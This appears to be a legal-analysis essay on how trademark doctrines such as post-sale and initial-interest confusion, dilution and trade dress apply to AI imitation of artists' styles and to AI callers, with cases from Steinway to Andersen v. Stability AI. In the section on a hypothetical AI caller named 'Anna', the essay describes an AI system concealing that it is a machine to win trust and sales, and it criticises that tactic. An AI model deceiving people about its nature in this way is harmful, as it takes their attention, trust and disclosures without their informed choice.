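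Hanuka's case is close to ordinary fraud, since the false name was already attached at the time of sale. The same is true of the writer Jane Friedman's case. In 2023 she discovered that Amazon was selling several books under her name that she had not written. They were in her style, covered topics she might have chosen, and appeared on her profile on the book site Goodreads. Amazon at first declined to remove them because she had not registered her name as a trademark, but it took them down after she went to the press.

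The Kim Jung Gi case is harder because nobody needs to lie. Kim was a South Korean illustrator, famous for drawing highly detailed scenes from memory in front of an audience. He died on 3 October 2022, aged 47. Three days later, a French developer who calls himself 5you released a model trained on Kim's drawings so that anyone could make pictures in Kim's style. 5you encouraged people to use the model and asked to be credited. Kim's fans were furious, and some sent death threats.

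Everyone who downloads that model knows what it is, but people who later see the pictures may not. Geddes sees a real risk that Kim's fans will mistake them for his work, and that somebody will deliberately sell them as unseen drawings. She adds that the imitations make his real drawings harder to find, even for fans who are never fooled. Trademarks are meant to reduce search costs of this kind.

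The best evidence on whether onlookers blame the artist comes from cases that did not involve AI. Members of the American far right altered comics by Sarah Andersen to promote genocide and Holocaust denial, using her handwriting. Angry fans wrote to her, and people kept phoning late at night until she got a new number. "People fell for it," she wrote. Raustiala and Sprigman argue that anyone who knows a brand well will notice the differences in a copy, but Andersen's fans knew her work well enough to be upset by the fakes. They may have overlooked small differences because the content shocked them, or there may have been few differences to see.

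The novelist Stephen King had a milder version of the problem. In 1992 he sued the makers of a film for marketing it as "Stephen King's The Lawnmower Man", although he had only written the short story behind it. He testified that critics who gave it bad reviews treated the film as a failure "on the part of King personally". The court stopped the filmmakers from using his name in that way but let them say that they had based the film on his story. King had printed reviews as evidence, and Andersen had the messages. An illustrator whose imitator is mediocre may have no such evidence, because people seldom write to an artist to say that her work seems to be getting worse.

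### Credit, and the obstacle in *Dastar*

Geddes thinks artists have two separate interests in attribution. They don't want to be credited with pictures they didn't make, a wrong she calls misattribution of authorship. They also want credit when somebody trains a model on their work, and she calls the lack of credit non-attribution of source. If the pictures from 5you's model spread without Kim's name, people who have never heard of him may think 5you or some user invented the style. Because these people have no opinion of Kim, none of Sheff's three kinds of confusion covers them.

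The two interests call for different labels. A statement that a picture is AI-generated would address misattribution, and a statement that the model learned from Kim's drawings would address the missing credit. Some users would welcome the first label, because they are proud of the pictures they prompted and want their names on them, which also benefits the artist. The person who listed the fake Hanukas wants people to think Hanuka made them, and only a legal duty would make him disclose that they are AI-generated.

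American law once gave artists a way to enforce such a duty. The Lanham Act prohibits a "false designation of origin" on goods, and in 1976 the comedy group Monty Python used it to stop the ABC network from broadcasting heavily cut versions of its programmes. The Supreme Court ruled out most of these claims in 2003, in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox*. Fox had failed to renew the copyright in a television series about the Second World War. Dastar edited and repackaged the series and sold it as its own, and Fox sued over the missing credit.

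The court held that the "origin" of goods means the producer of the physical objects, in this case the videotapes, not the creator of their content. It thought the law should not extend to matters "typically of no consequence to purchasers", and that a claim like Fox's would create "a species of mutant copyright law", under which a company could keep controlling a work after its copyright had expired. It was also concerned that publishers could be sued for failing to give credit if they left out the creator's name, and for implying the creator's approval if they included it.

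Geddes replies that people who buy videos care who made the programme, rarely who made the tape, and would blame the author if the narration were dull. She cites a commentator's example of a novel sold as John Grisham's that he did not write. On the prevailing reading of *Dastar*, the publisher has not falsely stated the book's origin if it correctly names the printer.

Geddes concludes that artists in Hanuka's position have no remedy, which seems slightly too strong. The company in *Dastar* left out a real creator's name, while the people selling fake Hanukas added a false one, and copying an old television series does not require forging a living artist's name. She acknowledges in a footnote that claims of false endorsement may survive. In 2020 a federal court in Pennsylvania let a musician sue the makers of a video game that had used his signature dance move, on the ground that players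 might think he had endorsed it. Artists who have presented the same complaint as false advertising have had less success, because several courts regard that as a way of getting around *Dastar*.

Geddes wants Congress to reverse the decision by adding a definition of "origin" that includes the author of a copyrighted work. She would allow people to copy a style and require only that they label the result honestly. To stop large companies from using the law to harass smaller artists, she would not let winning plaintiffs collect the defendant's profits or block the copying itself. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the false credit was material, and the losing side might have to pay the winner's legal fees. Congress could also limit claims to false statements, so leaving out a name would not be grounds to sue.

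The proposed wording may not have the effect she wants. She takes it from another scholar, Justin Hughes, whose definition applies only to works "protected by copyright". The US Copyright Office's position is that prompts alone do not make a user the author of an AI picture, so many of the fake Hanukas probably have no copyright. For those pictures, "origin" would seem to keep the meaning it has under *Dastar*. Congress could fix this with different wording, for instance by making it unlawful to name someone as the author of any work they did not create.

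Some scholars also fear that artists would avoid making anything that resembled existing work, or would feel obliged to credit others for pictures they drew themselves. Geddes answers that trademark law has always weighed clear information against competition, and that her limits on remedies would discourage most abusive suits. She concedes that the law would help only artists whose work people recognise, because nobody can mistake a picture for the work of someone they've never heard of. The law also would not protect readers from deception the author has agreed to. Grisham could license his name for a ghostwriter's books, and Kim could have licensed his to 5you without telling his fans.

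Imitators also keep some of their advantage when they label their work honestly. Geddes borrows the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg's example of a handkerchief in the style of the painter Piet Mondrian, which attracts buyers because it looks like a Mondrian, regardless of the small print.

The illustrator would get little from the reform. The Lanham Act covers only uses in commerce, and the man posted the caricature for fun. Even if he had sold it, he made no false statement about who drew it. Geddes's limits, which protect other artists from being sued over a resemblance, would also protect him.

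### An estimate of the lost buyers

Neither the British nor the American rules give the illustrator an easy claim. Sheff's five steps give a rough way to estimate how much one picture might cost her. All the percentages below are invented to show how the steps combine.

| Step | Share | 10,000 views | 10 million views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the style | 40% | 4,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Think she drew it | 30% | 1,200 | 1,200,000 |
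| Think worse of her | 20% | 240 | 240,000 |
| Buy illustrations | 5% | 12 | 12,000 |
| Hold back from hiring her | 10% | 1.2 | 1,200 |

With 10,000 views, an illustrator loses about 1.2 buyers. That would hardly matter to adidas or Rolex, but she may take only thirty commissions a year, so it is 4 percent of her work. With ten million views, the same percentages give 1,200 lost buyers, which would ruin her.

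The result is very sensitive to the percentages because it is the product of five of them. If each were half as large, the loss from 10,000 views would be about 0.04 of a buyer, or one buyer for every 27 such pictures. If each were twice as large, the loss would be 38 buyers. Someone who wanted a small or large estimate could get it without choosing a percentage that looked absurd.

The larger estimate also assumes too many buyers. One viewer in twenty might plausibly buy illustrations on a forum that editors read, but among ten million people that share would mean half a million buyers, and no illustrator has a market of that size. If only one viewer in 2,000 were a buyer, she would lose twelve buyers from ten million views. Many of the views would also be repeats, which would lower the loss further because an editor can only decide once not to call her.

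The table leaves out people who like the caricature. Of the 1,200 people who think she drew it, 60 buy illustrations, and 48 of those do not think worse of her. If one in 40 of those 48 hired her because of the caricature, she would gain 1.2 buyers and break even. Raustiala and Sprigman's advertising effect could therefore cancel the loss. It is less likely to do so when the fake is offensive, as in Andersen's case, because an offensive picture would attract hardly any buyers.

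She could find evidence for some of these figures. A survey could show editors the caricature and ask who drew it and what they thought of it, and the forum could tell her roughly how many people had seen the post. The final percentage would be hardest to establish, because it depends on commissions that nobody offered. Smith faulted Getty for not estimating how many watermarked pictures people had made, and a calculation like this, with measured figures in place of the invented ones, would at least be the kind of evidence that was missing. She would still have to persuade a court that buyers had changed their behaviour or probably would.

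Many pictures with modest audiences can together get as many views as one famous picture. If a thousand users each posted a caricature in an artist's style and 10,000 people saw each one, the total would be ten million views. Each user would cost the artist at most a small fraction of a commission, so it would not be worth her while to sue any of them, even if she could find out who they were. Greg Rutkowski's name had appeared in more than 93,000 image prompts by 2022. If each prompt had produced one picture with 100 views, the total would have been 9.3 million.

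The toolmaker is the only party connected to all of the pictures. But in the Getty case the tool itself added somebody else's trademark. When a user asks for a style and gets a picture with no name or mark on it, the confusion begins only when the user posts the picture. Sheff's objection to downstream confusion applies here, because American law limits a seller's liability for what its customers do later. The illustrator would have to show that the toolmaker was responsible for a mistake that it had warned its users about and that other people made elsewhere.

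## Initial-interest confusion and AI that first seems human or authentic

Initial-interest confusion ends before the purchase, unlike post-sale confusion, which arises after an informed purchase. In initial-interest cases, the trademark owner complains that his name drew the customer in.

A company can put a listener in much the same position by phoning her with an AI voice that sounds human and disclosing a minute later that it is artificial. The call deceives her for that first minute, so this is a borderline case for this report. By the time she decides whether to buy, she is a direct user who knows she is talking to an AI, like the man who ordered the mayor's caricature.

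### From pianos to a road sign

The doctrine goes back to a dispute between piano makers. Heinrich Steinweg started making pianos in Germany in 1835, moved to New York in 1850, changed his name to Steinway and founded Steinway & Sons. His eldest son, Theodor, stayed in Germany and made pianos under the old name. He then sold that business to three employees, one of them named Grotrian, and joined the New York firm in 1866. After the First World War, the Grotrian family changed its name to Grotrian-Steinweg, partly to help exports. It shipped 458 pianos to the United States in the twenty years from 1952.

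Steinway objected, and Grotrian asked a federal court to declare that it was doing nothing wrong. The pianos cost between $5,000 and $13,000, and buyers chose carefully. Grotrian argued that nobody had ever bought one thinking it was a Steinway.

Timbers (1975), in *Grotrian, Helfferich, Schulz, Th. Steinweg Nachf. v. Steinway & Sons*, wrote for the Second Circuit that Steinway did not have to prove confusion at the time of purchase. The harm was that a shopper would hear the name "Grotrian-Steinweg", suspect a connection with Steinway and consider the piano for that reason. Timbers wrote that "such initial confusion works an injury to Steinway." The trial judge had described how the shopper might then decide that the cheaper piano was at least as good.

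Besides the similar name, the evidence against Grotrian included a brochure that told English speakers to pronounce "Steinweg" as "SHTYNE-VAKE", another that copied Steinway's slogan, and an American dealer's description of the piano as "the original Steinway". But the injunction also stopped Grotrian from mentioning the real historical connection between the firms. Timbers upheld the injunction but cancelled the award of damages and profits because Steinway had known about the sales since 1957 and had done nothing for ten years.

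The same court went further in 1987. Mobil had used a flying horse as its symbol since 1931. Pegasus Petroleum, a company formed in 1981, traded oil in bulk and never used a picture of a horse. Its customers came from a group of about 200 companies whose traders checked a stranger's credit thoroughly before closing a deal, so none of them would have bought a cargo of oil from Pegasus believing it came from Mobil.

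Lumbard (1987), in *Mobil Oil Corporation v. Pegasus Petroleum Corporation*, nevertheless upheld the ruling for Mobil, because the name would give Pegasus "crucial credibility" early in a deal. A trader might listen to a cold call he would otherwise have refused, thinking that Pegasus might be connected to Mobil. A Mobil executive had testified that he investigated a new company only before closing a deal, not before first dealing with it, so his checks protected him from buying by mistake but came too late to keep him from listening by mistake.

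In 1999, the Ninth Circuit applied initial-interest confusion to the web in *Brookfield Communications, Inc. v. West Coast Entertainment Corp.* Brookfield sold a film database called MovieBuff. West Coast ran a chain of video shops with the slogan "The Movie Buff's Movie Store". The dispute was partly over metatags, keywords in a web page's code that visitors do not see but some search engines used to decide which pages to list.

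The judges accepted that someone searching for MovieBuff would probably see both companies in the results, and that West Coast's page prominently displayed its own name. They found no confusion about whose site it was. They still ruled against West Coast's use of the metatags, because some people looking for Brookfield's database would be content with West Coast's free one, and West Coast would have gained those customers through Brookfield's goodwill.

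To explain this, they imagined that Blockbuster, a competitor of West Coast, had put up a billboard saying that West Coast's shop was at Exit 7. The shop is actually at Exit 8, and Blockbuster is at Exit 7. Drivers leave the highway at Exit 7, fail to find West Coast, see a Blockbuster and rent a film there. They know they are in a Blockbuster, but the false billboard brought them there.

Putting up that billboard would be wrong, but it is a poor comparison for using a metatag. Blockbuster's sign states something false, and drivers act on it before they can check. West Coast's metatag put a correctly labelled link in a list of search results, and searchers could choose whether to click it.

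### Abolish it, or narrow it

The law professor Jennifer Rothman argues against the doctrine in *Initial Interest Confusion* (2005). Rothman says courts use the phrase both when a customer is mistaken before the sale and when the customer is merely interested in, or distracted by, another seller's product. The Lanham Act requires likely confusion, mistake or deception, so she thinks courts have no authority to impose liability for interest alone.

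Rothman gives the example of somebody who wants to download music legally but doesn't know what that kind of service is called. He types "itunes" into a search engine, hoping to find something like iTunes. If the results include Apple's competitors, he isn't confused, and he is better off. Similarly, a shopper who asks a supermarket clerk for Grey Poupon ends up in an aisle full of mustards and may leave with a cheaper one. Rothman thinks judges who treat this as a wrong have confused fair competition with no competition.

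Rothman accepts that the competitor is profiting from a reputation he did not build, but argues that the law permits it. When the Supreme Court let Kellogg sell "Shredded Wheat" in 1938, it agreed that Kellogg was sharing in a market another company had created, and held that this was not unfair. She distinguishes between harming a company's goodwill, which trademark law forbids, and benefiting from it, which is allowed so long as nobody misleads the customer. Apple may lose a sale to a competitor in the search results, but nobody thinks worse of Apple because of it.

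Rothman would still punish real bait and switch. A Grotrian-Steinweg dealer might advertise a "Huge Sale on the Original Steinways!" A woman drives a long way to the shop and discovers that the pianos are not Steinways. She either buys one anyway because she is there, or drives home having lost an afternoon and the cost of the petrol. The dealer has misinformed her either way, and it hardly matters that she learned the truth before deciding whether to buy.

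To cover cases like hers, Rothman proposes a rule against "pre-sale confusion". A trademark owner would have to show that reasonably careful potential buyers were likely to be mistaken, and that the mistake was more than trivial, judged by the time and money they probably lost. Someone who types "untied.com" instead of "united.com" lands on a site that criticises United Airlines, notices this at once and goes back. The airline could not sue over that mistake under Rothman's rule, even if the site links to other airlines.

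She rejects some milder reforms. Requiring proof that the trademark owner lost a sale would focus on businesses instead of the people misled. Requiring proof of intent would leave customers unprotected from accidental deception. Limiting the doctrine to competitors would not cover a car company that called itself Sony, whose buyers would be misled even though the real Sony lost nothing.

Grynberg (2004), in *The Road Not Taken*, proposes another way to narrow the doctrine, arguing that courts should base it on consumers' search costs and the cost of correcting their confusion, not on the trademark owner's goodwill. On this view, the drive to the piano shop matters because a buyer who has already spent an afternoon on the trip may settle for the wrong piano to avoid spending another.

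In *Searching for Confusion*, Zweihorn (2006) uses the same reasoning to defend the piano and oil cases but reject *Brookfield*. A driver who takes the wrong exit has to find her way back to the highway, but a person on the wrong web page can click the back button. Judge Berzon had criticised the billboard comparison on this ground in a 2004 case about Playboy's trademarks and search advertising. Zweihorn adds that the ruling against West Coast may have raised search costs, because a customer who remembered only its slogan could no longer find its site by searching for "moviebuff".

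Zweihorn would keep the doctrine for shops and telephone calls but drop it online. Rothman wants one rule everywhere because she thinks the same law should apply in a new medium even though the facts differ. Her approach suits AI better, because a company can run the same conversational system by phone, in an app or on a web page.

### Three American rulings from September 2025

The initial-interest confusion doctrine has survived criticism, but courts disagree on what it covers. The law professor Eric Goldman collects recent decisions on his blog and would reject the doctrine in every case. His post *The Initial Interest Confusion Doctrine Refuses to Die* quotes three decisions from September 2025 that point in different directions.

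In *Hoffmann Brothers*, a family quarrel had produced two heating and air-conditioning firms with almost the same name, and a jury had found no confusion between them. The Eighth Circuit, which covers part of the Midwest, had accepted the doctrine of initial-interest confusion only in 2021. It repeated that the doctrine does not apply to sophisticated customers who take great care over their purchases.

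That exception would probably have defeated both claims on which the doctrine rests, because Steinway's customers were careful and Mobil's were professionals. Timbers and Lumbard thought the doctrine was needed for such people because they exercise their care too late to stop themselves from taking an interest.

In *LoanStreet v. Troia*, a former employee posted complaints about LoanStreet on sites such as Reddit and Glassdoor, then bought Google advertisements with the company's name in the heading so that people searching for it would see them. The federal trial court in Manhattan explained that the Second Circuit requires plaintiffs who rely on initial-interest confusion online to prove intentional deception, but it still sent the case to a jury. The judge reasoned that although Troia sold nothing, he was competing with LoanStreet for the attention of people using the search engine. Goldman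 calls this "seriously stupid" because somebody who complains about a company is not its commercial competitor, and he is plainly right on the usual meaning of competition.

The third ruling, *Kyjen*, came from a federal trial court in Illinois and concerned bowls that make dogs eat slowly. Kyjen owns the trademark "fun feeder", and a competitor, ThinkPet, had used those words in its Amazon listings. The judge refused to end the case before trial because ThinkPet might have used the words to gain visibility from Kyjen's goodwill. He also thought initial confusion was more likely because people choose dog bowls without much care. Goldman objects that the doctrine adds nothing here, since the law already allows ThinkPet to describe a bowl as a fun feeder, and ordinary trademark law already covers using the words as a brand.

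Suppose the company behind the image tool buys a search advertisement headed with the illustrator's name, which works as a trademark. The linked page states immediately that the pictures are AI-generated. An editor looking for the illustrator reads the notice and orders a cheap caricature from the tool anyway. Under the Eighth Circuit's rule, the illustrator would probably have no claim, because an editor who commissions pictures for a living is a careful buyer. Her claim would be stronger if the visitor were the man who wanted a joke picture for a forum. The exception for careful buyers could therefore remove her protection where the lost customer was most valuable to her.

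In New York the illustrator would have to prove that the company meant to deceive, and a heading consisting of her name might be enough to reach a jury, as it was for LoanStreet. The reasoning in *Kyjen* would help her more, since the company obviously wanted the visibility that her name would bring. Rothman would ask what the editor learned from the heading. "Caricatures by" followed by the illustrator's name is false, but Rothman would protect "AI caricatures, cheaper than" followed by her name because it is a comparison.

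### A call that sounds human

Suppose a furniture company has an AI system phone people who once asked for its catalogue. The voice is friendly, hesitates now and then, and calls itself Anna. After ninety seconds of conversation about the listener's old sofa, it discloses that it is an AI assistant and quotes a price. The listener can then hang up or place an order.

This closely resembles Lumbard's cold call, but the company has borrowed nobody's name. It gets a hearing because people generally listen longer to a person than to a machine. No firm owns that habit, so there is no trademark to infringe and nobody in the position of Steinway or Mobil. A political campaign could use the same script on voters and disclose the AI just before asking for their support. Trademark law would fit that case even less well, because nobody is selling anything. Here the doctrine helps separate the complaints,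 which are easy to confuse.

One complaint, which the rival seller can make, is that its customers were diverted. The rival might be, for instance, another furniture company whose AI calls begin with a disclosure. A field experiment gives some idea of how many sales that company gives up by disclosing. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to scripted sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. The undisclosed chatbot sold as well as proficient workers and about four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosing the chatbot before the conversation reduced purchases by more than 79.7 percent.

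For every hundred sales that an undisclosed bot made, a bot disclosed at the start would have made about twenty, roughly as many as an inexperienced human. Disclosing at the start could therefore put a company at a serious disadvantage against a competitor that waits, which gives every company in the trade a reason to wait too.

The rival seller has a stronger complaint here than in *Brookfield*, because the competitor won by withholding a fact that evidently matters to customers. A randomised experiment in which that fact changed most people's decisions is very strong evidence that it is material.

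There is some case for disclosing a chatbot late, but the delay takes away the listener's choice of whether to talk to a machine. Luo and colleagues found that customers who knew about the chatbot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it did the job as well as a good salesman. A company could argue that these customers were prejudiced, and that late disclosure lets them judge the offer on its merits, as the shopper in the trial judge's account judges the cheaper piano. But that shopper had at least chosen to go and look at a piano. The listener might reasonably prefer not to discuss her sofa with a machine, however competent it is.

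The experiment is also old, and people in 2019 had much less experience of talking to capable machines. Luo and colleagues found that customers with earlier experience of AI reacted less badly to the disclosure. Customers may therefore react less badly now, at least on routine sales calls, though people who have had too many such calls could react worse.

The listener's own complaint is that the company took her attention. Ninety seconds is not much, and Rothman's rule would treat it as trifling. But a million such calls would take 25,000 hours from the people who answer, about as much as twelve people work in a year. Human callers could take as much time, but their employer would have to pay for every hour, which limits how many people it bothers. An AI caller removes most of that limit. This objection applies to cheap unwanted calls in general, however, and early disclosure would answer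 it only because more people would hang up sooner.

The complaint that trust survives the correction is the hardest of these to assess. Lumbard's trader learns that Pegasus has nothing to do with Mobil, but he may keep the good impression he formed during a pleasant conversation with Pegasus's salesman. The woman who talked to Anna for ninety seconds may still feel that somebody at the furniture company understands her, because correcting her belief about what Anna is doesn't necessarily correct the judgements she formed while she held it.

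Rothman would not let courts act on lingering impressions of this kind. She concedes that even a brief mistake may leave a customer with warmer feelings towards the product, but she thinks it is too hard to tell what influences a purchase. That was a fair objection to the piano case, where nobody could repeat the customer's visit with a different name on the piano. But a company that uses AI callers can give thousands of people the same script and vary only when it discloses that the caller is an AI. Luo and colleagues used this method and found that purchases fell less when the disclosure came later.

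Their result does not separate trust from attention, though. People who learn early that they are talking to a machine may hang up before they hear the offer, so late disclosure could increase sales just because more people hear the whole pitch. To isolate trust, a researcher would have to play everyone the same recorded pitch, make sure they all heard the end, and tell half of them at the start that the voice was artificial and the other half just before they decided. Any remaining difference would come from what people felt while they still thought the voice was human.

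Initial confusion would matter more for some decisions than for others. A pianist drawn to a Grotrian-Steinweg by its name can sit down and play it. A person considering a loan or a candidate for office can test much less, and relies more on whether the caller seemed honest.

### A singer's name in a search box

Unlike the AI caller, a chatbot listed under a singer's name imitates a particular person and borrows her reputation. A fan searches an app for the singer, taps on her name and picture, and sees a notice that everything in the chat is artificial. The fan stays and talks for an hour. Whether the singer agreed to the imitation is a separate question from whether the listing misled the fan.

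If the notice comes before the first message, the fan is mistaken only briefly, like a visitor to untied.com. Much then depends on how the chatbot is listed. Rothman discusses a company, Radiation Monitoring Devices, that copied the metatags of its competitor Niton, including one that described the site as the "Home Page of Niton Corporation". She would allow a claim over this if the confusion lasted, because a person who followed the link would probably think they had found the right company. A chatbot listed as the singer's official account raises the same problem, but a fan who picks one listed as an AI imitation of her has chosen a substitute.

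Rothman's Sony example shows why initial-interest confusion shouldn't be limited to disputes between competitors. Even if the singer has no chatbot of her own and lost nothing, the listing may have misled the fan into giving up her evening, and a rule about confusion ought to protect the fan too. But American trademark law generally wouldn't let the fan sue, although the singer could.

Music raises a different problem. A listener searches a streaming service for the same singer and finds, among her real songs, a track that an AI system generated in her voice. If the title says so, the search results work like the supermarket aisle, and the listener may even prefer the imitation. But if the track lists the singer as the artist and mentions AI only in the credits, the listener plays it, likes it, wonders why he hasn't heard it before, and learns that AI generated it when he reads the credits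 a minute later.

The listener seems to have learned the truth before spending anything. But if the service pays for each play beyond a certain length, he in effect made the purchase while still mistaken, with no time between interest and sale for a correction. The singer's complaint is then ordinary point-of-sale confusion, which is much easier to defend than the doctrine in *Brookfield*. If the service divides a fixed sum among artists according to plays, she and every other musician on it also receive slightly less, including rival sellers whom nobody imitated.

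### Whether easy exit removes the harm

Zweihorn's argument about the back button seems to apply to all of these cases. The fan can close the chat, the listener can skip the track, and hanging up on a salesman takes no longer than leaving a web page.

But the back button helps only people who know they have a reason to leave. In a list of search results, visitors see the label before they decide, so leaving is easy from the beginning. In the call from Anna, the company decides when the listener finds out. She could have hung up at any moment during those ninety seconds, but she had no particular reason to. An easy exit therefore cannot excuse a late disclosure.

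Leaving also does not undo what she has already done. Suppose the call came from a lender instead of a furniture company, and she had explained how much she owed and why she had fallen behind before the disclosure. She might have told a machine less, or nothing. In *Keeper Security v. Keeper Tax*, a dispute between two software companies that Goldman also reports, an Illinois court reasoned in November 2025 that people take little care when they download a free trial and may take more later, when they have to share sensitive information. A bot that asks its questions before the disclosure gets the information while the person is still taking little care, or at least before she knows to consider that she is talking to a machine.

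Rothman's measure could accommodate this with a small change. She counts the time and money a customer loses through a mistake. If a court also counted what the customer revealed, a two-minute call from the lender would no longer be trifling, though the fan's second of confusion about a clearly labelled chatbot would be. The call about the sofa would remain permitted unless somebody could show that the trust it created had changed what people bought.

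Being able to leave easily doesn't help the people who stay. The Ninth Circuit was right that some visitors looking for Brookfield would be content with West Coast and have no wish to leave. Rothman's answer is that they were free to choose, which is convincing where a truthful link brought them there. It is less convincing for Anna's customers, because the furniture company got their attention by letting them believe something false. The company could remove the objection by moving its disclosure to the first sentence of the call, but it would lose many sales if its customers still behave like those of 2019.

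## Style mimicry and the loss of exclusivity, distinctiveness and sales

The furniture company deceived its listener for ninety seconds. Much of the AI imitation that artists complain about involves less deception, and how much depends on what the artist loses. The illustrator's style stops being exclusive when onlookers cannot tell the imitations from her own drawings. It can become less distinctive even to people who are not mistaken about who made any particular picture. The man who wanted a caricature of the mayor can decide not to hire her while knowing every relevant fact.

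### Exclusivity

In *Foreign counterfeiting of status goods* (1988), the economists Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro modelled a market in which buyers of fakes know the goods are fake. People buy luxury labels partly for the status of being seen with them, and a fake lets them have that status without paying for the quality. Each fake also slightly reduces the status that everyone who owns the real thing gets from it. Economists call this a negative externality, meaning harm to people outside the transaction.

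Suppose 1,000 people own a genuine handbag, and each values its exclusivity at 100, minus 0.02 for every copy that onlookers think is real. With 2,000 such copies, each owner loses 40 and all owners together lose 40,000. The copies may still do more good than harm. If the 2,000 buyers' gains, after subtracting the price, are spread evenly from 0 to 50, they average 25 and total 50,000.

The owners lose a combined 20 for each extra copy. Someone who gains 35 from a copy gains more than the owners lose, but someone who gains only 5 will also buy one because he doesn't bear that loss. The total would be higher if only the 1,200 people who gain more than 20 bought copies.

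| Copies | Loss to owners | Gain to copy buyers | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,200 | 24,000 | 42,000 | 18,000 |
| 2,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |

Grossman and Shapiro analysed two policies against counterfeits: confiscating more of them and putting a tariff on low-quality imports. In this example, a charge of 20 on each copy would work best, since it would deter only the people who gain less than 20. Confiscating all 2,000 copies would help the owners but leave people as a whole 10,000 worse off. Different numbers, for instance 3,000 owners, could easily favour the owners, so the model doesn't show whether fakes are good or bad in general.

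The owners don't suffer this loss if onlookers can spot the copies, because nobody then thinks the wearer owns the real thing. Sheff calls the loss "status confusion" and thinks trademark law should ignore it. Baker and Collins (2025), in *Trademarks and Clarity in Consumer Expression*, defend some protection against it on behalf of consumers. Their example is Salt Life, a brand for people who love the ocean. If discount shops may sell T-shirts with its logo, people with only a casual interest in the ocean will wear them, and a devoted surfer can no longer use the shirt to show her devotion. An exclusive right lets the brand's owner raise the price until the casual fans stop buying.

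Baker and Collins acknowledge that the owner would raise the price further than is good for society, so a court must choose between a signal that too few people can afford and one that conveys too little. They distinguish their theory from accounts that treat brands purely as signs of difference, and name the trademark scholar Barton Beebe's work on distinctiveness as a close relative of their own. The distinction matters for the handbags because a bag that only sets apart the person carrying it gives other people no information they could use, unlike a shirt that reliably identifies surfers. It is therefore harder to see why a court should keep the bag scarce for her.

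An original drawing by the illustrator can carry status too. Suppose a restaurant owner paid her £900 to draw him and hung the result by the door. Once imitations of her style are common in town, his guests may assume that he made the picture with an app, and he then loses the status he paid extra for. A signature used to settle such doubts, but it is less reliable now that ChatGPT has put cartoonists' signatures on pictures they never drew. The illustrator loses money later, when the next restaurant owner offers her only £400.

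### Distinctiveness

Dilution depends less on people being mistaken. American trademark law recognises two kinds. In *blurring*, a famous sign starts to bring other things to mind, so it identifies its owner less well. In *tarnishment*, someone else's use of a similar sign gives people unpleasant associations with the original.

The clearest recent example involves Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation house. In March 2025, people posted large numbers of ChatGPT pictures that looked as if the studio had drawn them. According to reports that Geddes cites, some users applied its gentle, whimsical style to graphic war photographs, and the White House shared a Ghibli-style picture of a woman crying as immigration officers arrested her. Hardly anyone can have thought that Studio Ghibli drew that picture. But someone who has seen it may remember it when watching one of the studio's films, and a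 child who first sees the style as a filter for holiday photos may never associate it with the studio.

Geddes fears something similar for Kim Jung Gi. She argues that as people see his style in pictures that don't mention him, the memory of Kim will fade. The risk is greater for him than for Studio Ghibli because he died in 2022 and can't make new drawings to remind people whose style it is.

These effects are plausible but hard to prove. A researcher could show one group a few dozen imitations and another group unrelated pictures, then ask both what the studio's style brings to mind and what they would pay to see its next film. If the first group thought of the studio less often, or more slowly, that would be some evidence of blurring, but it would not show that the effect lasted until the film came out. British law requires evidence of that sort, and Getty's claim about its reputation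 failed for lack of it.

The illustrator could not bring a dilution claim, because the law reserves such claims for famous marks. Studio Ghibli is famous enough, but it would have to persuade a court that a drawing style is a mark. There is also reason to hope the claim would fail. Throughout the history of art, painters who joined a movement have often made its founder's style less distinctive, and the founder could not reasonably demand that they stop.

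### Why anyone may copy a style

Copyright protects the expression in a particular work and leaves ideas, concepts and methods free for everyone to use. To infringe, a new picture must be *substantially similar* to an existing one in its protected parts. One common test is whether an ordinary observer who was not looking for the differences would overlook them and find the two pictures' aesthetic appeal the same. Geddes quotes this test from a 1960 case about fabric designs. The illustrator never drew the mayor, so there is no drawing of hers to compare with the caricature.

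Geddes wants style to stay free for anyone to imitate, because artists imitate one another as a tribute, to learn to make something new, and to show that they belong to a group. But she also explains that artists tolerated this rule for so long because, until recently, few people had the skill to imitate a distinctive style well. That protected artists without any legislation. Although nobody decided to end this protection, AI has removed most of it.

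American courts have occasionally protected a style through *trade dress*, the overall look of a product or its packaging when buyers treat it as a sign of who made the product. Geddes cites two examples. In *Romm Art v. Simcha* (1992), a federal court in New York stopped a company from distributing posters and limited editions that resembled the work of the Israeli artist Tarkay. In *Hartford House v. Hallmark* (1988), the makers of a line of greeting cards with a distinctive combination of features won an order against Hallmark for selling cards that buyers were likely to confuse with theirs.

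Both decisions predate *Dastar*, in which the Supreme Court warned against using trademark law as a substitute for copyright, and a court today might be less generous. They also depend on confusion. Tarkay's publisher could complain that people would mistake the other posters for Tarkays, but that argument would be much weaker if the posters had "not by Tarkay" printed across the bottom. Trade dress therefore gives an artist some protection, but mainly against imitations that mislead buyers.

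Sarah Andersen, whose comics the far right had altered, and several other artists are testing how far the idea extends to AI. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the first copyright suit against makers of generative AI, they sued Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway AI. They first claimed that the companies had violated their right of publicity, then replaced that claim with two under the Lanham Act, according to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024). One alleges false endorsement, meaning that the companies made it look as if the artists approved of the product. The other alleges that Midjourney took their trade dress.

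In August 2024, Judge Orrick allowed both claims against Midjourney to go ahead. Midjourney had put the artists' names on a list and in a showcase, and the artists argued that its model worked as a "trade dress database". According to The Fashion Law's *Snapshot*, Orrick thought these points together made the claim plausible. Midjourney objected that the artists had identified nothing false. Orrick answered that the test was whether consumers were likely to be confused, which he would consider later, with evidence.

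The database argument is ambitious because it is aimed at the tool rather than any one picture, but it may depend on the published list of names. If Midjourney had trained on the same drawings without ever mentioning Andersen, users would have had less reason to think she had agreed to anything, and the trade dress claim would have had to rest on her style alone.

Orrick also let the artists pursue two copyright theories that would give them a claim even if no user ever asked for a picture in their style. According to JIPEL, a New York University law journal, the first is that the model itself is an infringing copy because it contains the artists' works in a transformed state, and the second is that distributing the model therefore distributes the works. Both depend on whether the model actually contains the works in some form. In early 2026, Orrick moved the hearing at which he might decide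 such questions from November to 17 February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026).

### Market dilution

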